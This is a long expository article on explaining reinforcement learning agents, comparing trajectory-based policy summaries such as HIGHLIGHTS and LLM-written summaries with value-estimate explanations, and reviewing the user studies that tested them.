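# Explaining reinforcement learning agents with example trajectories or with value estimates

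## What there is to explain: policies, trajectories and value estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have trained such agents to play Atari video games, to play Go and to control simulated robots. The learned behaviour is encoded in the weights of a neural network rather than in written rules. People cannot interpret these weights directly, so anyone who builds or relies on an agent needs another way to learn what it does and why. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to develop such methods.

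Someone explaining a reinforcement learning agent usually has two kinds of material to work with: a record of the agent's behaviour, which people can watch, and the agent's predictions of future reward, which many training methods produce. Each is the basis for a family of explanations, and knowing where the material comes from helps in understanding what people can learn from it.

### The learning loop

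At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. The environment, which may be a game, a simulator or the physical world, then returns a reward (a single number) and a new situation. This repeats until the episode ends, for instance when a game is lost, or continues forever. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the field's key concepts, distinguishes a state, a complete description of the situation, from an observation, which may leave things out. Atari agents work from observations. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) received the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. A person watching the same game on an ordinary screen sees details that the network never received.

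An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy may fix one action for each situation or give every action a probability. A trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one stretch of the agent's behaviour, and a clip is a short video of part of a trajectory. One policy can produce many trajectories, because the starting position, the environment and the policy itself may all involve chance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats a policy as inducing a probability distribution over trajectories, and any single recording is one draw from that distribution.

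The agent aims for a large total reward over time, so a good action may earn nothing now and a lot later. Most training methods also make later rewards count for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, set below 1, once for every step until the reward arrives. A larger discount factor gives distant rewards more weight relative to immediate ones, and according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, practitioners commonly choose one close to 1. Small differences near 1 have a large effect. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original amount with a factor of 0.99, but about 0.6% with a factor of 0.95.

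### One number for the whole future

The Q-value of an action is the discounted future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \,\right]$$

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, rₙ is the reward that arrives n steps from now, and 𝔼 is an average over everything that might happen after the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. The state value, V(s), is the average discounted future reward from situation s when the agent follows its policy from the first action onward. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for any but the smallest problems, so a network learns to approximate them. Its outputs are value estimates, which can be wrong.

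Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give a small example of how much such an average conceals. A drone can move up or down. The path down leads past four coins worth 1 point each, which the drone collects one, two, three and four steps from now. The path up leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, four steps from now. The discount factor is 0.95. For moving down the sum is

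$$0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3 + 0.95^4 = 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52$$

and for moving up it is

$$4 \times 0.95^4 = 4 \times 0.8145 = 3.26.$$

So the drone goes down. Someone who saw only 3.52 and 3.26 might take this for a near-tie between two similar futures. The futures are quite different: a steady trickle of small rewards on one path, and on the other a wait of three empty steps for a single large one. Without discounting both paths are worth exactly 4 points, so the whole gap of 0.27 comes from the discount factor. Had the developers chosen 0.99, the Q-values would be 3.90 and 3.84. With 0.5 they would be 0.94 and 0.25. The drone takes the coins in every case, but the margin says as much about a training setting as about the two paths. (At 0.95, the chest would have to be worth more than about 4.33 points before the drone preferred it.)

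Many other futures would yield the same two numbers. A single reward of 3.71 points on the next step also has a discounted value of 3.52. Q-values also average over chance, so a chest worth 8 points that the drone reaches half the time gives 3.26, the same as a chest worth 4 that it always reaches. This is why Towers and colleagues stress that the Q-value can be calculated from the expected rewards, but they can't be recovered from it. Methods that show a Q-value's parts, by source of reward or by time, therefore need a network that has learned the parts separately.

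Q-values can also mislead because they count the reward used in training, which may differ from the score on the screen. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that they could use the same learning parameters for games with very different scoring. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. Under that rule, the drone's chest would count for 1 point and the Q-value for moving up would fall from 3.26 to 0.81, even though the drone's environment would be the same.

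### Agents that act on value estimates, and agents that only train with them

Whether a Q-value explains a choice depends on how the agent chooses. Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), in which the Q-values determine the policy. The network takes the situation as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action (between 4 and 18 actions in the seven Atari games they used). The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. During training, it also acts at random some of the time so that it keeps trying different actions. Mnih and colleagues began with entirely random play and reduced the random share to one action in ten over the first million frames.

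The training procedure draws steps from a store of past play. For each step, it adds the reward that followed to the discounted Q-value of the best next action, then moves the network's original prediction slightly towards that sum. Over many updates, a reward that arrives late in a game changes the Q-values of the earlier actions that led to it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), described by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a policy that outputs action probabilities directly and a critic, a network that learns value estimates to guide the policy's training. This design is called actor-critic. After the policy has acted for a fixed number of steps, PPO calculates how far the result of each action beat or fell short of the critic's state value. This difference estimates the advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*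 (2024) defines as the Q-value of an action minus the state value. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO's contribution is to remove the incentive to change any action's probability too much in one update. In the setting that worked best in Schulman and colleagues' comparison, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability.

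Suppose that halfway through PPO training, the drone's policy moves down 90% of the time and up 10% of the time. A perfectly accurate critic would put the state value at 0.9 × 3.52 + 0.1 × 3.26, or about 3.50. Moving down then has an advantage of about +0.03 and moving up has one of about −0.24, so training shifts the policy further towards the coins. But the critic outputs only the 3.50, and an explanation based on that value alone can't compare the two actions. The critic also plays no part in choosing actions after training, so deleting it wouldn't change how the drone flies.

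When a DQN agent isn't moving at random, "it moved down because 3.52 is more than 3.26" literally describes the last step of its computation. For a PPO agent, a similar sentence describes, at best, something that influenced the policy earlier, during training, and that the policy may reflect imperfectly. The link is closer when the policy and critic share part of a network, which Schulman and colleagues allow, because training the critic then also changes features the policy uses. Even then, the critic's output is evidence about the agent but doesn't cause its move.

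### What an explanation has to do

Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, adopts a two-part definition of explainability. A model is explainable if we can extract an explanation of its decisions from it and people can understand that explanation, ultimately well enough to predict what the model will do. Extracting an explanation is of little use unless the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what produced the agent's behaviour. Towers expects regulators in particular to care about truthfulness, while consumers need explanations that are simple and still accurate.

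An explanation can easily be faithful or understandable without being both. The Q-values 3.52 and 3.26 are an entirely faithful explanation for a DQN drone, but they don't help most people understand its choice. "The drone likes coins better than chests" is easy to understand but false. If the chest were one step away and the coins stayed where they are, moving up would be worth 3.80 against 3.52, and a drone with accurate Q-values would take the chest. Its original choice depended on how soon the points arrived. An explanation that merely sounds right will fail on new cases like this, which is a good reason to test explanations by asking people to predict or diagnose something. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) found user studies in only 55 of 238 papers squarely within the field.

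Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the drone moved down just now. A global explanation describes how an agent behaves in general, such as that it takes early rewards over late ones of equal size. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives through their trajectories, pairs this distinction with another common one, between intrinsic and post-hoc methods. Intrinsic methods build the agent in a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. Post-hoc methods explain an opaque agent after it has been trained. Recordings are post-hoc, since any agent that acts can be recorded. Value estimates are harder to classify. A DQN agent already has Q-values, but to show their parts, developers generally have to change what the network outputs and retrain it.

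### Recordings and value estimates

Recordings show what an agent does. A viewer can follow a clip of the drone heading down and picking up four coins without knowing about discount factors. The clip doesn't show what the drone would have gained on the other path, or whether the choice was close. Value estimates give the agent's predicted reward for both the action it took and the one it didn't, but readers need to understand what predicted reward means.

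A game of Go shows how much trajectories and value estimates can differ. Towers recalls the fourth game that the program AlphaGo played against the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At move 79, the program estimated that it had a 70% chance of winning. By move 141 the estimate was below 20%, and the program resigned. The record of moves shows that AlphaGo lost, and an expert could argue from it about where the program went wrong. The evaluations also show that AlphaGo still considered a win likely at move 79.

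Recordings can give global or local explanations. A policy summary, which is a small set of clips or a text meant to convey a whole policy, is global, while clips chosen because they resemble the present situation are local. Value estimates start out local because a Q-value applies to one action in one situation, and building a general picture from them takes extra work.

The survey by Saulières groups methods by what they explain, which puts example trajectories and value estimates in different branches. Of the works it covers, 176 explain a policy, 90 explain a single action and only 13 explain a particular sequence of behaviour. Among the policy-level works, 13 summarise the policy with recorded sequences, while 88 use by far the most common approach, which is to make the policy itself readable as a tree, a set of rules or a program. Among the action-level works, 10 explain actions by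 expected reward, and 8 of those divide the reward into named types. The largest action-level group, with 32 works, uses saliency maps, which are images that mark the parts of the input that most influenced the network's output. Comparisons across branches are uncommon, since only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of any other reinforcement learning method.

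## Choosing recordings that summarise a policy

Someone who watches an agent to understand its policy will learn little from most of what they see. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. Viewers may give up before the car does anything revealing. Sports scouts face the same problem with players, and deal with it by cutting together short videos from many games.

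Amir and Amir defined this idea as a precise problem. Given recordings of an agent, the task is to choose k trajectories so that a person who watches only those gets a good sense of the policy. Each trajectory is a run of l consecutive situations and actions, and k is small and fixed in advance because the viewer's time is limited. The definition leaves open which criterion to use for choosing the trajectories, and researchers have since tried many.

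### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS, the method Amir and Amir proposed, favours moments when a bad choice would cost the agent a lot. If two streets lead to the office equally fast, it hardly matters which one the car takes. Missing a motorway exit matters more. The method measures this with the agent's own Q-values, as the gap between the best and the worst available action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

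Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9.8 and 9.7. The importance of the situation is only 10 − 9.7 = 0.3, since even the worst action leads to nearly as much reward as the best. If the Q-values are 10, 2 and −5, the importance is 15. The highest Q-value alone doesn't distinguish the two situations, because it is 10 in both. Saulières traces this measure to Clouse's 1996 work, and other researchers had used the gap to decide when a teacher program should advise a learning one.

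The procedure runs as follows, with the settings from Amir and Amir's experiments:

1. Let the trained agent play 50 simulated games, and compute I(s) at every step.
2. Add the current situation to the summary if it has fewer than five clips, or if I(s) is higher than the lowest score in it. In the second case, drop the lowest-scoring clip.
3. Wait ten more steps, then save the last 40 situations as the clip, so that the viewer sees what led up to the moment and what came of it.
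4. After each addition, ignore the next 50 situations, so that clips don't overlap.

The fourth step can make HIGHLIGHTS miss the peak of an encounter. Suppose a ghost closes in on Pac-Man over 20 steps while the gap climbs from 8 to 15. If 8 is already enough to enter the summary, HIGHLIGHTS takes that moment and skips the later peak of 15. The clip ends ten steps later, possibly before the encounter is over. Its score stays at 8, so a later clip can displace it more easily. Amir and Amir chose to process games as they happen because this saves time and memory. They note that the method could also work through stored recordings and so find the peaks first.

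Ranking by importance alone can fill a summary with five versions of one event. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new score is higher. Similarity can be measured, for example, by the distance between lists of numbers that describe the two situations. Suppose a summary holds four ghost encounters, with scores of 15, 14, 13 and 12, and a clip of Pac-Man eating a power pellet, with a score of 6. A new ghost encounter scores 12.5. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet clip because it has the lowest score. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new encounter with the ghost encounter it most resembles, perhaps the one with a score of 14, and leave the summary unchanged. A summary can still contain similar clips under this rule, but it is less likely to.

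The viewer sees only behaviour, but value estimates determine which behaviour is shown, so the two kinds of explanation are not independent. If the Q-values are wrong, the summary may leave out the moments when the agent's choice matters most, even though each clip is an accurate recording. Settings that affect Q-values also affect the selection. A different discount factor changed the gap between the drone's Q-values for the coins and the chest but not its choice, so the same behaviour could be included in one summary and left out of another.

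The method also needs Q-values, which a PPO critic doesn't output. For agents without them, researchers often look for moments when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. This criterion differs from the Q-value one because a policy can be almost certain of an action even when the alternatives would reduce the return only slightly.

### Do the clips help people judge an agent?

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on a version of Ms. Pac-Man in which regular pellets earn 10 points and power pellets earn 50. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. The researchers trained one agent for 200 games, one for 400 and one for 2,000. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 respectively, so the first two were close and the third was clearly better.

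Forty people recruited online saw summaries of two agents side by side, with the game score hidden. They chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents each time they picked the better one. Everyone saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, and the first five clips of play. The last kind is roughly what a person would see by watching until they ran out of time.

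With HIGHLIGHTS, people's odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high as with the opening clips and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. (If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would put them at about 78% with HIGHLIGHTS.) The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the 400-game agent against the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir's explanation is that the two weaker agents are hard to tell apart whichever clips people watch, while the weakest and strongest differ so much that random clips are enough. The opening clips were misleading when people compared the weakest and strongest agents, because the strongest took more risks early in the game and several participants concluded that it would soon die.

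A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. The ratio is large partly because plain HIGHLIGHTS did worse on this pair than in the first experiment, but the advantage remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments. The other two pairs showed no significant difference between the two methods. This time both methods beat random clips overall, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

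Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the second experiment they did much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

Choosing the better of two agents is a fairly coarse test. Someone could pass it by noticing that one Pac-Man eats ghosts and the other gets eaten, without understanding what either agent is trying to do. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, gave participants a more demanding task and switched to agents with deep neural networks. They trained three DQN agents on the Atari version of the game. One received the normal reward, one received reward only for power pellets, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

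The original importance score worked badly for these agents. The Atari game offers nine actions, and some are interchangeable in many situations, such as "left" and "up-left" in a corridor. An agent may almost never try some of them, so their Q-values can be arbitrarily low without meaning anything. Huber and colleagues found that two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions, so they measured the gap between the best and the *second-best* action. The earlier example, with Q-values of 10, 2 and −5, now scores 8. The change matters more when the values are 10, 9.9 and −5. The score then falls from 15 to 0.1, because the agent has two good options and only has to avoid the bad one.

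This fixes one problem but creates another. If a driver can swerve left or right to avoid a child but mustn't go straight on, most people would call the situation important, yet the second-best rule scores it near zero. Which rule is better depends on whether the lowest Q-values reflect real dangers or just actions that the agent never explored.

Huber and colleagues also worked from stored recordings of 10,000 steps per agent. They went through the situations starting with the highest-ranked and rejected any that looked too much like one already chosen or the frames around that one. To set the cut-off, they measured the distances between 1,000 random situations and used the closest 3% as a guide. Each summary showed five chosen situations with ten steps on either side of each, which made 105 steps, or about 1% of the recording.

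Each of the 133 participants saw a summary made of either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without a green saliency map overlaid. In one task, they chose up to three objects that mattered most to an agent's strategy, and Huber and colleagues scored the choices against answers fixed before the study. For the power-pellet agent, for example, choosing Pac-Man or power pellets earned a point and choosing anything else lost one. In the other task, participants chose the better of two agents, as in the original study.

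| | Random clips | Random clips with saliency maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for naming important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Share of correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Better-chosen clips helped people name the important objects, and the improvement was significant both with and without saliency maps. They also helped people choose between agents, but that improvement was significant only in the groups without maps. The maps themselves made no significant difference in either task. So the choice of situations mattered more than the extra information the maps gave about each one, even in the object task, where Huber and colleagues had expected the maps to matter more.

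The maps may have failed partly because people couldn't interpret them. Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the object task mentioned the green areas. In pilot studies, some people took widely scattered attention as a sign of a careful agent, when it meant that the agent hadn't learned what to look at. The 17 people with AI training who completed the comparison task did better with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them per group.

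### Other reasons to show a moment

Large gaps in Q-values pick out moments of decision, but people may want to see something else, such as the intermediate states an agent should aim for. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a method for finding these states, shows examples from a small Pac-Man game in which the states with large gaps represent such goals poorly. Amir and Amir point out a deeper problem, which is that a weak agent may fail to recognise the situations that people would consider important. In that case, the agent's Q-values are the wrong guide to its weaknesses.

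Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose several criteria, which they call interestingness elements. They compute them from statistics that the agent can collect as it learns and plays:

- **Frequency.** Which situations does the agent meet most often, and which most rarely?
- **Certainty.** In which situations does it nearly always do the same thing, and in which does it vary?
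- **Value.** Which situations have a state value at least as high as every situation that can follow (a local maximum), or at least as low (a local minimum)?
- **Sequences.** What is the agent's most likely path from a local minimum to a local maximum?

They measure certainty by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the N available actions, where p(a) is the share of times that it chose action a:

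$$\xi = -\frac{\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)}{\ln N}$$

The result is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it uses all the actions equally often. An agent that divides its choices equally between two of four actions gets ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. A high number can mean either that the agent hasn't learned what to do or that several actions are about equally good.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements on Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a road and then over a river on logs. They built two flawed agents to compare with a well-tuned one. The first saw cars from too far away and hesitated. In 2,000 test games it lost 3,027 of its 4,326 lives by running out of moves, and it reached level 2.0 on average, while the tuned agent reached 4.6. The second was trained with a 10,000-point penalty for falling in the river. It never jumped, so it never finished the first level.

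Sequeira and Gervasio compared 11 kinds of summary. Six showed a single element, three mixed the two extremes of a dimension, one had a clip of every kind, and one was a single sequence from a low point to a high point. Of the 82 people recruited, 77 did the task carefully enough to be included. Each saw six of the 11 kinds, with the three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. Participants rated how likely each player was to reach advanced levels and how much help it needed. Sequeira and Gervasio then measured the distance between participants' relative ratings of the three agents and the agents' real relative performance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

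| Clips in the summary | Error about reaching advanced levels | Error about needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| High points | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Low points | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half high, half low | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from low to high | 0.12 | 0.02 |

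People who saw only frequent situations judged the agents' relative progress almost perfectly but were badly wrong about which agents needed help. People who saw only rare situations were good at judging which agents needed help but bad at judging progress. Showing two clips of each kind removed most of both errors. These figures compare only three agents, so the small differences between rows mean little, but a jump from 0.06 to 0.92 is hard to attribute to noise.

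The summary with one clip of every kind did badly, even though it was longer than most of the others and had the most varied clips. Participants were also least confident with it. Sequeira and Gervasio think people underrated the agents because half of the clips showed rare situations or situations where the agent's choices varied. They also suspect that the variety confused people. Viewers had no captions explaining why each clip was included, and a clip of a rare accident looks just like a clip of a common one.

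None of the summaries gave people a good picture of the agent that feared water. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was getting onto the logs. Sequeira and Gervasio used deaths in each region as the right answer for where an agent needed practice. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so the scoring would have penalised a viewer who correctly named the river.

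Some researchers model how a person infers a policy or a reward from examples, then choose the clips from which that model learns most. In two studies that Huber and colleagues review, people predicted an agent's actions better when the model matched their own reasoning, but people seemed to reason differently in different settings. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also accounts for what the viewer already believes about the agent's reward, so two people with different expectations should see different clips.

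Other extensions change what a summary shows. *I Don't Think So* (2021) picks moments when two agents disagree, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds the sources of expected reward to HIGHLIGHTS clips. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents. In a study with 20 people, these team summaries helped participants answer questions about how the agents coordinated. Participants rated them slightly more complete than a baseline, but no better in other respects.

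### Showing behaviour in unfamiliar situations

All of these rules select from recordings of what the agent did. If a robot always starts in the same room and has learned a good route from there, its recordings will show that route and little else, and no rule can select a clip of it in a room it never entered.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, deal with this by steering the agent somewhere new. They pause the agent at a random point in its run, and a second policy, built for exploration, takes over for a fixed number of steps to move it to a place it wouldn't normally visit. Then the original policy resumes, and the viewer sees what it does. Because the exploration policy uses ordinary moves, the new situation is always one the agent could reach, which placing it at a random spot in the simulator wouldn't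 guarantee.

A test of the method used a small grid world with four connected rooms. The agent had trained starting from one room and usually failed when it started from another. Participants watched ten recordings of the agent starting from the room used in training. They then saw it start from the unfamiliar room and chose which of three continuations showed what it actually did. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded.

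People were right 36% of the time with recordings that included steered detours, 15% with recordings of "critical" moments (those at which the policy was most certain of its action), and 4% with random recordings. Each group had ten people, who answered ten questions each. The difference was statistically significant, but random guessing would have given 33%. The recordings with detours seem to have prevented a mistake, but they didn't teach people to recognise the agent reliably. People in the other two groups did far worse than chance, which requires a consistent wrong belief, probably that an agent that does well in one room will do well in the next. Frost and colleagues noticed this assumption among their participants.

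In a second task, the three groups predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point. They were right 69%, 64% and 63% of the time, with no significant difference. The test also favoured the method, because the rooms were simple enough for Frost and colleagues to write a perfect exploring policy by hand. In a larger environment, someone would have to train that policy, and the explanation would miss any places it failed to reach. The method also cannot help with places that are unreachable during training, or with a world whose physics have changed throughout.

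The result still affects how to interpret the Pac-Man studies, in which participants judged agents in the same game the clips came from. A summary that works for this purpose may give people false confidence about how the agent will handle a new level, because it shows competent behaviour at many important moments but only in familiar situations.

### Do the best runs show typical behaviour?

HIGHLIGHTS scores single moments. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs from beginning to end. They multiply the Q-value gap at each step by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then take the average over the run:

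$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Big(\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\Big) \times \left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

Here τ is the run, |τ| is its number of steps, and V(s_final) is the state value at the goal. A step with a gap of 15 counts for 13.5 if its state value is 90% of the goal's, and for 3 if it is 20%. Clifford and colleagues tried several other factors in place of this ratio of state values, including how decisive the policy was, but the ratio gave the best results.

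They trained PPO agents on two standard control tasks and saved runs throughout training, so the collection included both poor early attempts and good later ones. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad, the five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Ranking by the gap alone gave five runs with an average reward of 117, all of which reached the 1,000-step limit without a clean finish. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height, the difference was slight, with 68.8 steps for the top-ranked runs and 70.0 for those ranked by the gap alone.

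From the top-ranked runs they then select the one with the best outcome. At each step of that run, they force the agent to take a different action and let the policy continue from there. Comparing the outcomes gives a viewer a concrete answer to "why this path and not another?" In Acrobot, every such detour from their chosen run took longer. Some detours from the run chosen using the plain gap were shorter, so that run wasn't the best available.

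A summary of the agent's best runs doesn't show how it usually behaves. Suppose an agent attempts 100 landings, scoring 207 points in each of 60 and −100 in each of the 40 that end in a crash, for an average of about 84. A summary of the five best runs shows five landings at 207, and it would look the same if 95 of the 100 attempts had crashed. Because the recordings come from all stages of training, a chosen run may also come from an earlier version of the policy than the one in use.

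This can't be settled from the reward figures, because a ranking can score well on them just by finding high-reward runs. Sorting the runs by recorded reward would score at least as well as any other method, without using Q-values. By this measure, the five runs that hit the time limit count as a failure of the plain gap, but a developer would surely want to know that the agent sometimes drifts about for 1,000 steps. The comparison with detours has a similar weakness. If luck affects the runs, the best of many was probably lucky, and a detour without the same luck will tend to look worse. Clifford and colleagues report no study with people. They say the method offers less insight into a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of the same quality.

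Studies with people suggest that leaving out failures makes a summary less useful. In the second Pac-Man experiment, participants who correctly preferred the 400-game agent often mentioned that the other agent was caught by a ghost in its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. A rule that kept only successes would have cut the clip they mentioned. Amir and Amir had already noted that scouting videos tend to show only what went well, and they wanted summaries of agents to include failures. Ranking by stakes can include them because the score depends on what could go wrong, regardless of the actual outcome.

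In Frogger, one agent dithered in front of cars. People's ratings of how far it could get were much further from the truth after they saw its high points (a distance of 0.95, on a similar scale from 0 to 1) than after they saw its low points (0.48). But people who saw only low points underrated the well-tuned agent, so a summary made entirely of failures is also lopsided.

A balanced set of clips doesn't tell viewers how common each thing is, either. Two clips of success and two of failure could come from an agent that fails half the time or from one that fails once in a thousand games. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, say that a summary should convey how likely each situation is, cover the interesting situations well, and be short enough for people to manage. The Pac-Man and Frogger videos included no figures on likelihood, and the researchers hid the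 game score because participants could have read the answer from it. Developers don't need to withhold this information outside an experiment. With almost no effort, they could put "2 of 50 games" under a clip or, as Sequeira and Gervasio suggest, print the agent's overall record beside it.

### Summaries in words

A written summary can state how often an agent does something or what it generally does, whereas a viewer of clips has to infer this. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which uses a large language model to write the policy summary. First, a captioning program puts into words what the agent can see at each step of a recording ("facing a locked door with a key to the left"), what it does ("move forward"), the reward and the episode number. The language model then receives these captions, a description of the environment and instructions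 to summarise the agent's behaviour.

Long recordings don't fit into the language model's input, so the system splits them, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. Because the model gives a different answer each time, the system asks for several candidate answers, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists. It keeps the candidate whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range. Admoni and colleagues reason that the closest candidate would be too general and the most distant one too peculiar.

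They used gpt-4-turbo, an OpenAI model much less capable than newer ones, on nine agents in two kinds of environment. Seven agents acted in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds with keys, doors and lava, and two in Crafter, a 2D survival game modelled on Minecraft. Some of the output is quite specific. For instance, one agent in the door-opening task could see only a 3-by-3 patch around itself, and the output described this agent as following the wall on its right until it met an obstacle.

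To check such claims, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries from the same instructions. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and matched them by hand, giving half a point for partial matches. Recall, the share of the students' claims that also appeared in the model's summary, averaged 0.840. Precision, the share of the model's claims that the students supported, averaged 0.839. Recall was lowest, at 0.687, for the agent that had learned the door-opening task best. Every student rejected the model's plausible claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path", which none of them had seen it do.

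So about a sixth of what the model wrote lacked support, and a reader has no way of telling which sixth. The remaining claims have a subtler problem. Matching experts means that the model described the videos as a knowledgeable person would, and a knowledgeable person can also misread an agent. The highest precision of all, 0.929, went to the summary of a Crafter agent that picked every action at random. Its published claims speak of a "poor survival strategy" and of a failure to learn from past mistakes. None of them says that the agent acts at random, which is the whole truth about its policy. The experts agreed with nearly everything in a description that attributes bad strategy to something with no strategy. (For a random agent in MiniGrid the model did better, and reported no clear strategy.)

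Admoni and colleagues then compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 people. Participants first watched a two-minute video of an agent in the door-opening task, then rated a summary of each kind. The text scored higher on all eight measures of quality, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. One said that the agent sometimes seemed to turn random corners and that the text "explains why".

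That comment deserves some suspicion because the language model had only captions of what the agent saw and did, not the agent's Q-values or network. Any reason in the comment is therefore a guess, like a spectator's. Such an explanation can describe behaviour accurately without being faithful to how the agent chose its actions. Clips don't show how the agent chose either, but they don't offer reasons, and viewers know that they are supplying their own.

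A second task measured what people had learned. Each participant received only one kind of summary and, for each summary, had to pick the agent it described from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but were not right more often. As in the Pac-Man experiments, people's impressions of a summary were a poor indicator of how much it helped them.

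A program can test a written statement about behaviour if the statement is precise enough, an advantage of text that Admoni and colleagues didn't use. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, design their explanations to be tested this way. They divide each measured quantity into levels such as low and high, group the recorded situations in which the agent took a given action, and report the conditions that each group has in common in sentences of the form "feature 1 is low and feature 2 is high". A program can turn these sentences back into rules for choosing actions. Terra and colleagues then count how often the rules pick the action that the agent took, and use the rules to act in the environment to see how well they perform.

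A claim like "checks for walls" would never get through this process, because it can't be turned into a prediction of the next action. But the sentences are stiff and cover only common conditions. Terra and colleagues do use a language model, but only to translate a user's question into a database query. They tried three models for putting the results into words, then went back to a fixed template after the models left out some information and misreported some of the rest.

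## Finding recorded behaviour that bears on one decision

A policy summary is little help in explaining why Pac-Man turned back at a particular moment. Recordings can also explain a single decision, if a program finds the ones that bear on it. A recording can be relevant as an analogy, because it shows what the agent did in a similar situation and what happened next, or as a cause, because the agent learned from it to act this way. Analogies and causes can look quite different. For example, if an agent fell into lava a few times early in training and has stayed well away from it since, a search for similar moments in its recent games will find more careful detours, which look nothing like the falls that taught it to avoid lava.

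### Clips of similar moments

Towers designed the Dataset Similarity Explanation to find analogies. It needs recordings of a trained agent and an embedding, which is a function that turns each observation into a short list of numbers, so that similar observations get similar lists. To explain a new observation, the program takes these steps:

1. Embed the observation, and find the recorded observation whose list of numbers is closest to it in straight-line distance.
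2. Show what the agent did from that point on, as a clip of n frames.
3. Exclude every recorded observation within n steps of the chosen one, so that clips can't overlap, and search again until there are enough clips.

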